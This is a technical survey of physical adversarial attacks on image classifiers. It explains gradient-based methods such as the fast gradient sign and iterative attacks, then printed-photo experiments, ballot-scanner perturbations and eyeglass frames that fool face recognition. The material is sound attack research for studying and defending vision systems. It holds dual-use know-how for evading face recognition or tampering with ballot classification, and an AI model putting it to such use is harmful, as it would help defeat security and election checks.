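# Physical adversarial attacks on computer vision with white-box access: printed images, stickers and 3D-printed objects

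## Adversarial examples, input gradients and white-box access

A physical adversarial attack is a change to an object in the world, such as a sticker on a road sign, that makes a computer-vision model misidentify what its camera records. The best-known demonstrations date from 2016 to 2018, when researchers fooled models with printed photographs, patterned eyeglass frames, stickers on stop signs and a 3D-printed turtle. In each case, the researchers had the model's weights and used them to compute which changes would most increase its error.

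Physical attacks grew out of earlier work on image files. An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and returns one label, usually with a probability for every possible label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. The alteration is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they attacked AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time. Their perturbations were too faint to see, averaging about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, yet AlexNet labelled the altered photographs as ostriches, whatever they showed.

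Computer security researchers made the same discovery independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made a simple classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 and got malicious PDF files past detectors. A linear PDF detector almost always failed after the attacker added five to ten keywords to a file. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes most state-of-the-art neural classifiers as susceptible to adversarial attacks.

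### What an attack aims at, and where it happens

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $m$ the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker names the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which is easier. The words need some care in older security papers: Biggio and Roli keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, and speak of "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks for the distinction made here.

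Biggio and colleagues instead fixed a maximum distance from the original input and searched within it for the point that the classifier would get wrong with the highest confidence. Most of the methods below also limit the change and make the attack as strong as possible within that limit. The limit is a convenient substitute for the requirement that a person still reads the image correctly, but an imperfect one, since a sticker on a stop sign can be large and bright without confusing any driver.

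*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which change the object or interfere with the imaging itself. In a physical attack, distance, angle, lighting and the camera's processing all distort the perturbation before the model receives it.

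### The loss and the input gradient

To search for a harmful perturbation, an attacker needs a measure of harm. The loss supplies one. It is a single number for how wrong the model's answer is, and for a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image $X$ with label $y$ comes to

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$$

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

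The input gradient, written $\nabla_X J(X, y)$, measures how much the loss would change if each colour value of each pixel changed slightly. Where the gradient is positive, increasing the value raises the loss. Where it is negative, decreasing the value raises the loss, and where it is near zero, a small change has little effect. Gradients can also help explain what a network has learned to use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents a related quantity, the gradient of a label's score, as a way to map which parts of a picture a network relies on.

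Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, computes the input gradient in a single backward pass. The model first processes the image layer by layer and stores the intermediate results. The algorithm then works back from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus at each layer to turn the loss's sensitivity to that layer's outputs into its sensitivity to that layer's inputs. The first layer's inputs are the pixels, so the last step yields the whole input gradient. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing a gradient this way typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the model once, and always less than six times, however many inputs there are. Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the change in the loss would take a separate run for each value. For Inception v3, the Google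 classifier in several of the early physical attacks, this would mean more than 268,000 runs per picture, because the model takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses a single backward pass to map the influential pixels for one label; each published map averages ten of these maps, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

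### Why a small change in the right direction does so much

A change too small to see can make a model misclassify an image, even if the model copes well with blurry and noisy photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with only a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

For a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. If the model has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each input may move by at most 0.05, an attacker who wants a higher score moves every input with a positive weight up and every input with a negative weight down. Each move adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and together they raise the score by 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, each still changes the score by 0.005, but about half the changes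 are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. The typical shift is then 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16.

The effect on the model's answer depends on the starting score. Suppose the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, and the correct label starts with a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. Random changes of this size would typically leave the probability between 86% and 90%. Changes that use the gradient's signs to lower the score bring it to −3 and the probability to 5%.

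The gap widens with the number of inputs $n$, because the aligned shift grows with $n$ and the random one only with $\sqrt{n}$. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than Inception v3 has, the aligned shift would be 500 and the random one 1.6. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the square-root relation for linear classifiers. It also shows that an attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker needs. A sticker is not a random choice of directions, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that partial control can be quite effective.

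Szegedy and colleagues distorted handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got every digit wrong when they instead used perturbations roughly one-sixteenth that size, computed to fool the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, in a direction chosen from the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

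Many deep networks are linear in pieces, with a different set of effective weights on each piece, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same sum to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary evidence from a direct test, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different linear pieces and the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but only a rough guide for deep networks, although the attacks do work on them.

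### Three methods that use the gradient

The simplest method applies the worked example to a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Here $y_{true}$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the limit on the change per pixel. The method needs only one backward pass and uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which the classifier GoogLeNet classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

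A single step trusts the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh at each one. This is their basic iterative method:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})\big)\Big\}$$

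The step size is $\alpha$. After every step, the clipping function changes any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range of 0 to 255 to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on that scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 steps for $\epsilon = 16$.

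Both methods are untargeted. They push the image away from the correct label and leave open where it lands, which on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, can mean that one breed of sled dog becomes another. To get more serious mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the label that the model itself considered least probable for the image:

$$y_{LL} = \underset{y}{\arg\min}\; p(y \mid X)$$

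$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_N^{adv} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})\big)\Big\}$$

The sign changes from plus to minus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen label. Replacing $y_{LL}$ with any other label gives a general targeted attack.

None of the three methods is certain to succeed on a given image. Kurakin and colleagues compared them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, feeding the perturbed files directly to Inception v3. The fast method halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest perturbation limit they tried, 2 out of 255, and raising the limit to 32 reduced accuracy little further. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images at fairly small limits, with finer perturbations that left the picture intact.

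### Who can compute the gradient

Backpropagation uses the weights of every layer it passes through, so an attacker who wants the exact input gradient needs the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and its weights (the numbers that training produced). White-box access here means knowing both. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also requires knowledge of the training data, which is not needed to compute the gradient. An attacker who has the architecture and weights but has never seen a training image falls into NIST's intermediate "gray-box" class. That attacker can still run every method above, and so counts as white-box here.

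Under black-box access, the attacker cannot see the weights and can at most submit inputs and read outputs. How much the attacker can do depends on what the model returns. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several cases, which the table lists alongside the others.

| Access | What the attacker has | What becomes of the input gradient |
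|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | Exact, from one backward pass |
| Architecture without weights | The design of the network, perhaps similar training data | Exact only for a stand-in that the attacker trains |
| All scores | A probability for every label, for any image submitted | Estimated from many queries |
| Top scores only | Scores for the few highest-ranked labels | Estimated, provided the wanted label stays on the list |
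| Labels only | One label or a ranked list, without scores | Estimated indirectly, from how well the wanted label holds up under random noise |
| No queries | General knowledge of the task | Exact only for a stand-in model |

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries per image with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. Better algorithms have since reduced these numbers, but a gap remains. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, reports that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed within that limit.

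The stand-in in the table is a surrogate model. The attacker computes gradients on it and hopes that the result will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the real target. Biggio and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well against their PDF detectors as full knowledge of the target. Surrogates are less effective for physical attacks on vision models, where Wei and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks are usually weaker against models other than the one that supplied the gradients. A later section covers how far an attacker can get without the target's own gradients.

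These categories all describe what an attacker knows. NIST lists what an attacker can alter separately, as capabilities. Someone who uploads files to an online classifier controls every pixel but may know nothing about the weights. A physical attacker who has the weights of a road-sign classifier can compute the input gradient to machine precision, but still cannot directly set a single pixel of the image that the car's camera takes. The attacker can alter only the sign, and the printer, light, viewing angle and lens all affect how it appears in that image. Kurakin and colleagues had full knowledge of Inception v3 but no direct control over its input when they printed their adversarial images and photographed them with a phone.

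## Printing a perturbed image and photographing it

Before 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks with adversarial examples fed the altered image files directly to the model. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether such images would still fool a model after being printed and photographed. Their perturbations changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person sees as slight noise or not at all. The colours of a printout under indoor light can easily be off by more than that, so there was good reason to doubt that the attack would still work.

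### From file to paper to phone

The researchers laid out several pairs of clean and adversarial images on each page, with a QR code in every corner, and printed the pages on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. They then photographed each page by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. Software located the four QR codes, used their positions to correct the perspective, and cut out each picture as a square of the original size. Inception v3 then classified the cut-out pictures. If the software missed one of the codes, the researchers discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.

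They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in normal indoor lighting. They deliberately did not control the angle, distance or light carefully, because such variation could destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. They computed every perturbation on Inception v3 as if the file would go directly into the model, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who took the camera into account could achieve.

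Kurakin and colleagues tested the fast, basic iterative and least-likely-class methods, each with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the change per pixel, and ran every combination in two cases. The "average case" used 102 randomly chosen images. The "prefiltered case" used 102 images that the model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed, with the correct label outside its top five predictions and a probability of at least 0.8 for its top prediction. The prefiltered case corresponds to an attacker who tests each image on a private copy of the model and prints only the ones that work.

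### The destruction rate

To measure how much of an attack the printing and photographing undid, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. This is the share of successful digital adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after some transformation $T$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C(X_{adv}^k, y^k)}\;C(T(X_{adv}^k), y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C(X_{adv}^k, y^k)}}$$

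Here $X^k$ is the clean image, $X_{adv}^k$ its perturbed version and $y^k$ the correct label. $C$ equals 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and the bar swaps these values. The denominator counts the images on which the digital attack worked, meaning the model got the clean file right and the perturbed file wrong. The numerator counts how many of those the model gets right again after the transformation.

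In the prefiltered case, every image meets both conditions by construction. Each product in the denominator is 1, the denominator is simply $n$, and the formula reduces to

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(T(X_{adv}^k), y^k)$$

which is the model's accuracy on the photographs. For the fast method at a limit of 16, the model classified 5.1% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, and the destruction rate is also 5.1%.

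With random images, the destruction rate can differ a great deal from the change in accuracy. At the same limit, accuracy under the fast method was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photos, but the destruction rate was 12.5%. Accuracy barely changed because photographing restored the correct label for some images and lost it for about as many others.

The destruction rate favors the attacker because an image counts as surviving whenever the model misclassifies its photo, even if poor photo quality caused the error. Any wrong label counts, even for the least-likely-class method, which is designed to produce a particular one.

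### The strongest digital attack survived worst

The table gives the results for two of the four limits. The first four columns of percentages are for random images, and all figures are for the model's top prediction.

| Method and limit | Accuracy, perturbed files | Accuracy, perturbed photos | Accuracy, clean photos | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
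| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

The least-likely-class method was by far the most effective on the image files at a limit of 16, reducing the model's accuracy to 1%, but it was the least effective on the photos. The simpler fast method kept most of its effect when the images were photographed. An attacker using it at this limit could expect the model to misclassify almost two-thirds of the photos and to leave the correct label out of its top five guesses for about a third.

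The model also made mistakes on the clean photos, so they are a useful baseline. Relative to that baseline, the fast method at a limit of 16 lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, and the least-likely-class method lowered it by 11. At a limit of 4, the least-likely-class method lowered accuracy on the photos by only one point, although it had lowered accuracy on the files from about 80% to 10%.

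Each row is based on about 100 images, and the destruction rates on even fewer, so differences of a few points mean little. The ranking of the three methods is much more reliable, because it is the same at all four limits for both random and prefiltered images.

Kurakin and colleagues explained the ranking by the kind of perturbation each method produces. Unlike the fast method, the iterative methods do not always change pixels by the full amount allowed, and their finer patterns depend on exact combinations of many pixel values. These patterns are very effective when intact, but printing and photographing easily disturb them. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*. They write that most attacks with small perturbations manipulate "non-robust features", which are patterns that help a model predict the label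 but that slight disturbances destroy, and that only a few such attacks work outside the computer.

Prefiltering, which meant printing only images that had already fooled the model with high confidence, unexpectedly helped the attacker only with the fast method. At a limit of 16, it lowered that method's destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1%, but raised the rate from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods often reach very high confidence through delicate adjustments that do not survive being photographed.

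The selection of images may also have affected the results. For the least-likely-class method, the model classified 95.8% of the clean prefiltered photos correctly, against 71.1% of the random ones. The filter had evidently selected images that were easy to recognise, and the model may recover the correct label more readily on such images once the perturbation weakens. For the fast method, the clean photos were about equally hard to classify in both runs.

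### One distortion at a time

Printing and photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To measure these effects separately, Kurakin and colleagues took 1,000 other images and applied one distortion at a time by computer: changed brightness, changed contrast, blur, random noise, or JPEG compression. They then computed the destruction rate for each distortion.

Changing brightness or contrast did little harm to the attacks. At a limit of 16, the destruction rate stayed below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. This makes sense because these changes shift or stretch all the pixel values together and leave the pattern of the perturbation in place. Blur, noise and JPEG compression alter the pattern itself. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, noise changes each pixel separately, and JPEG discards fine detail. For the iterative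 methods, these distortions raised the destruction rate to as much as 80% to 90%. None of them reached 100%, and the fast method was the most robust of the three attacks, as it had been with printed images.

When the picture is flat and the camera faces it, which is the only arrangement the experiment covered, a perturbation is therefore threatened less by the lighting than by the loss of fine detail. Kurakin and colleagues did not look for extreme angles or lighting, and they used one printer, one phone and, in the measured experiments, one model. They also showed some printouts to a phone app that ran a different model, a demonstration of transfer that a later section discusses. They did not let the attacker choose a label freely, and they did not report how often the least-likely-class method produced its target label.

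*Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (Jan, Messou and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test that did count hits on the target label. It also used 102 ImageNet pictures, Inception v3 and the least likely label as the target, with a higher noise level of 30, an inkjet printer and an iPhone 6s. The basic iterative attack, which was not adjusted for printing, produced the target label for every digital file but for none of the photographs. The model still misclassified 31% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 3% of the clean ones. Raising the noise level to 70 increased the share of photographs classified as the target label to only 1%.

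### Bringing the printer and camera into the attack

The obvious remedy, including the printer and camera in the calculation, is difficult because backpropagation needs a derivative for every stage between the file and the loss, and physical printing does not provide one.

Jan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the printer and camera. They printed and photographed 200 pictures, and the network learned to turn each file into its photograph. Given a new picture, the network produces a simulated photo, and the attack adds its perturbation to that instead of to the original file. They chose this approach because of a small experiment in which they put 30 images through four rounds of printing and photographing. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, the images scored 0.69 after the first round, then 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. Most of the damage happens in the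 first round, so a picture that has already been printed and photographed once degrades less the next time.

They combined this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many sampled views. EOT alone achieved the target label in 78% of the photographs, and adding the simulated printer and camera raised this to 91%. The perturbations also worked with other devices, with a success rate of 90% for a different phone and 97% for a higher-resolution laser printer.

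Better knowledge of the printer may not fully explain the gain. When Jan and colleagues started from real photographs instead of simulated ones, the success rate was 84%, although real photographs should have worked at least as well. They suspect that the simulation loses some of the picture's original features, making the picture easier to attack.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) kept the real printer and camera and dealt with the missing derivative by a shortcut known as the straight-through estimator. At each step, they print the current version of the image, photograph it, and feed the photo to the model to get the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels of the photo. For the remaining stage, from photo back to file, they pretend that the printer and camera had changed nothing, and apply the gradient for each pixel of the photo to the same pixel of the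 file. In the notation of the basic iterative method, one step reads

$$X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_N^{adv} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_Z J(Z, y_{true})\big)\Big\}, \qquad Z = T(X_N^{adv})$$

where $T$ is the actual process of printing and photographing. The only difference from the ordinary attack is the place where the gradient comes from: the photo $Z$ instead of the file.

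This approximation is wrong in detail but good enough to be useful. A pixel that is brighter in the file will normally be brighter in the photo too, so the gradient's sign usually carries over even if its size does not. Each step starts from a fresh photograph, which shows which parts of the perturbation the printer has destroyed, so the attack can build up others in their place. The cropped photo must line up closely with the file, or the corrections are applied to the wrong pixels.

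Xu and colleagues tried this on six images with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and made 113 printouts. With projected gradient descent, a close relative of the basic iterative method, the model classified none of the photographed images correctly at any limit from 4 upwards. In the 2016 experiment, the model still classified 48% of the photos correctly under the basic iterative method at a limit of 4. However, six images are very few. If the model could still recognise one such photo in three, it would miss all six about 9% of the time. The method also requires more from the attacker, who needs the printer and a camera as well as the model's weights, and has to print repeatedly. In a separate simulator test, the same approach produced a faint patch that lowered an object detector's AP50, a standard accuracy score, from 43.29% to 4.22%.

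Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, project the pattern onto the object instead of printing it. They photograph the result, update the pattern and project it again, which is far quicker than reprinting. They first measured how much printing weakens a patch. Patches that lowered the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted digitally lowered it only to 0.90 as stickers, even though the stickers were printed on a professional press worth about $35,000. On average, 99.34% of a patch's pixels differed between the file and the photographed sticker. This figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it counts any difference, however small. Photos of an unchanging laboratory scene, taken 30 seconds apart with the same camera, already differed in 78% of their pixels.

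With a projector, Biton and colleagues made a detector miss a cup that the same patch had failed to hide when printed, and they repeated the attack outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. However, the projected patterns change the image more than the printed ones do, so projection does not keep a perturbation invisible. It also requires a stationary target, a suitable surface, preferably a light one, and a clear line of sight from the projector.

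### Printed ballots

The largest tests of small printed perturbations come from research on voting. A paper ballot has an oval "bubble" beside each name, and a scanner determines whether the voter has filled it in. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has broken into a ballot-printing company and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that a classifier counts them as filled. White-box access is more plausible here than in most settings, because US guidelines for voting machines call for manufacturers to publish how their equipment classifies marks. The researchers trained their own models and did not attack any that election officials use.

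As in the 2016 experiment, Mahmood and colleagues computed the attack without accounting for the printer, but here printing degraded the images more. An office laser printer has only black toner and imitates grey with patterns of tiny dots, a process called dithering, so the scanned bubbles came out darker and noisier than the files. Even without an attack, the models' accuracy fell from over 99% to under 90%, and the researchers had to add a network that removed noise from the scans before the models classified them.

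A perturbation limit of 16 out of 255 was enough to make all six models classify every blank bubble in the digital files as filled. After printing and scanning, a simple linear classifier still got every bubble wrong, and the vision transformer CaiT got 86% wrong. Another transformer, Twins, got 16% wrong, the convolutional network ResNet-20 got about 4% wrong, and two other convolutional networks made no mistakes. A model's errors on the files were a poor predictor of its errors on the scans. For example, at a limit of only 4, ResNet-20 misclassified every perturbed file but none of the scans.

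In the follow-up study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of perturbation by printing and scanning 144,000 adversarial bubbles. These covered six attacks on four models at six strengths each. The attacks differ mainly in how they limit the change to the image. An $l_\infty$ limit, the kind used so far in this section, caps the change at each pixel. An $l_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an $l_1$ limit caps the sum of their sizes, which favours larger changes at fewer pixels. So that the attacks could be compared fairly, six election-security experts looked at printed samples and voted on how strong each attack could be before it became noticeable.

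As in 2016, printing most weakened the attacks that had been strongest on the files of images perturbed to fool the network VGG-16. On the files, the $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ attacks left the model with 0% accuracy, and the $l_1$ attack left it with 50%. On paper, accuracy recovered to 100% under the $l_\infty$ attack and 94.6% under the $l_2$ attack, but only to 70.8% under the $l_1$ attack. The $l_1$ attack was the most effective on paper for three of the four models.

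The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of attack. CaiT's accuracy under the $l_1$ attack was 49.9% on the files and 50.1% on the scans, so printing gave it practically no protection. Half the test bubbles were blank and half filled, and 50% accuracy in these tests commonly means that the model classifies every blank bubble as filled. Under the same attack, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 0% on the files to 97.1% on the scans.

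Kamal and colleagues also measured how faithfully the printer reproduced each perturbation. None of their three measures of similarity between the digital and printed versions predicted which attacks succeeded. By two of the measures, the printer best reproduced an attack that changes a single pixel, but the printed version of that attack did not change any classifications in any of the four models.

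## Patterns a printer can reproduce: the eyeglass-frame attack

A faint perturbation spread over a whole picture is of little use against a face recognition camera, because nobody can recolour their face by precise, invisible amounts. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, instead printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a camera. The frames cover only a small part of the image, but their colours can be as strong as the printer can produce. The wearers attempted both dodging, an untargeted attack in which the model identifies the wearer as anyone else, and impersonation, a targeted attack in which it identifies the wearer as one chosen person.

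### What happens to a colour on paper

An attack computed in software can ask for any mixture of red, green and blue. A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, its gamut, and replaces anything outside that range with something duller. Even within the gamut, the colour on paper usually differs from the colour in the file. The camera then blurs any detail that is too fine for its pixels. (3D printing has colour errors of its own, which the next section covers.)

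Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure how accurately one printer reproduced them. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. For one colour in twenty, the difference was about 25 or more. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid than requested.

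Their patches, designed for vehicle roofs and aerial cameras, can lose fine detail when photographed. A patch 2 metres wide with 256 coloured cells along each side has cells about 8 millimetres across. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of roof, it spans about seven cells in each direction, and the camera records only their average colour.

Limiting a patch to the duller colours a printer can reproduce does not always weaken an attack. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues compared patches that differed only in their available colours. Restricting the patch to the printer's measured gamut made it more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of a scene, but less effective against two of four object detectors. Printed patches on model cars had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the modest success rate that the simulation predicted.

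Faint perturbations are more vulnerable to these losses. When Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces digitally, they fooled the model every time with an average change of 1.7 colour levels per face pixel. They thought such a faint change was unlikely to survive in print, because printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because errors that vary randomly between pixels largely cancel, as in the linear example in the first section.

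### Changing a few pixels by a lot

The eyeglass frames occupied about 6.5% of the face image, or some 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. If a model were linear and gave similar weight to every pixel, an attacker limited to this area would have to change each pixel about 15 times as much as one who could alter the whole image to get the same effect. Changes that large would look like heavy noise across a whole face, but people expect some colour or pattern on a pair of glasses.

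A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), examines how large the changes must be. The researchers attacked four face recognition models digitally and capped how far any colour value on the frames could move, on a scale of 0 to 1. With a cap of 0.12, impersonation succeeded in only 3% to 13% of attempts, depending on the model, even though that cap is almost twice the largest limit in the 2016 experiment with printed photographs. With a cap of 0.47, it succeeded in 78% to 100%. The attack with the tighter cap also ran for fewer steps, which may explain part of the difference.

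Strong patterns are also less affected by inaccurate colours. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated random colour errors of up to 20%. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 83.3% for a patch that used the full brightness range, and from 74.2% to 27.3% for one restricted to about a quarter of the range.

### The models and the basic attack

Sharif and colleagues attacked three face recognition models with white-box access. The largest was a published 39-layer network that recognised 2,622 celebrities and was among the best of its time. It could not recognise the researchers, so they reused its first 37 layers in two smaller models. One recognised five people from their laboratory and five celebrities, and the other recognised three of the researchers and 140 celebrities. Both smaller models correctly identified about 97% of test photographs.

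The attack starts with frames in a solid colour, such as yellow, and places them on a photograph of the wearer. It then follows the input gradient for up to 300 steps, changing only the colours of the frames. These changes lower the loss for the target's identity or, for dodging, raise the loss for the wearer's own.

With digital frames, dodging always worked against all three models. Impersonation always worked against the two smaller models and in 92% of attempts against the largest. To make the patterns work on a real face, the researchers extended the calculation:

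$$\underset{r}{\arg\min}\;\; \sum_{x \in X} J(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here $r$ is the pattern on the frames, $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, and $t$ is the person to impersonate. $TV$ measures roughness and $NPS$ is the non-printability score. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight these two terms, and the researchers set them to 0.15 and 0.25.

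### One pattern for many photographs

A pattern computed for one photograph may depend on the exact expression and head position. The sum over $X$ forces a single pattern to work on all the photographs. The researchers took 30 to 50 pictures of each wearer without the frames, in slightly different poses. At every step, the program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses never sit in exactly the same place. With about 30 photographs, the calculation took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop.

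### Total variation

The second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

In a checkerboard of zeros and ones, every pixel differs by 1 from the pixel below it and the pixel to its right, so it contributes $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In a solid colour every pixel contributes zero, and in a pattern of wide bands only the pixels along the edges contribute. The optimisation therefore tends to produce broad patches of colour rather than fine speckle. Broad patches look more natural, and a camera records them more reliably.

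Smoothing may help even when the pattern isn't printed. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed adversarial patterns on a phone held near the mouth. They expected smoothing to matter less on a screen. Against a commercial face recognition camera, the smoothed patterns succeeded in 56% of trials and the unsmoothed ones in 48%. With only five volunteers, the difference could be due to chance.

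### The non-printability score

The third term steers the pattern towards colours that the printer can produce. To find these, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the result to a set $P$ of 30 representative colours. They defined the score of a pixel with colour $\hat{p}$ as the product of its distances to all of them:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

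A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a printer can produce only two grey levels, 0.1 and 0.9. A pixel with a value of 0.5 is 0.4 away from each, so it scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A pixel with a value of 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0 = 0 because the printer can reproduce it exactly.

The definition works less well with a larger palette. If the printer can also produce 0 and 1, the score for 0.5 falls to a quarter of its previous value, 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. But the colour is no easier to print, because the nearest printable level is still 0.4 away. With 30 colours, each at a distance of 0.5, the score would be about one billionth. Even summed over all the pixels of the frames, scores this small would hardly affect the optimisation. In full colour, a distance can exceed 1, so an extra colour can raise the score, but most distances are below 1.

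Using the distance to the nearest printable colour avoids the problem:

$$\min_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

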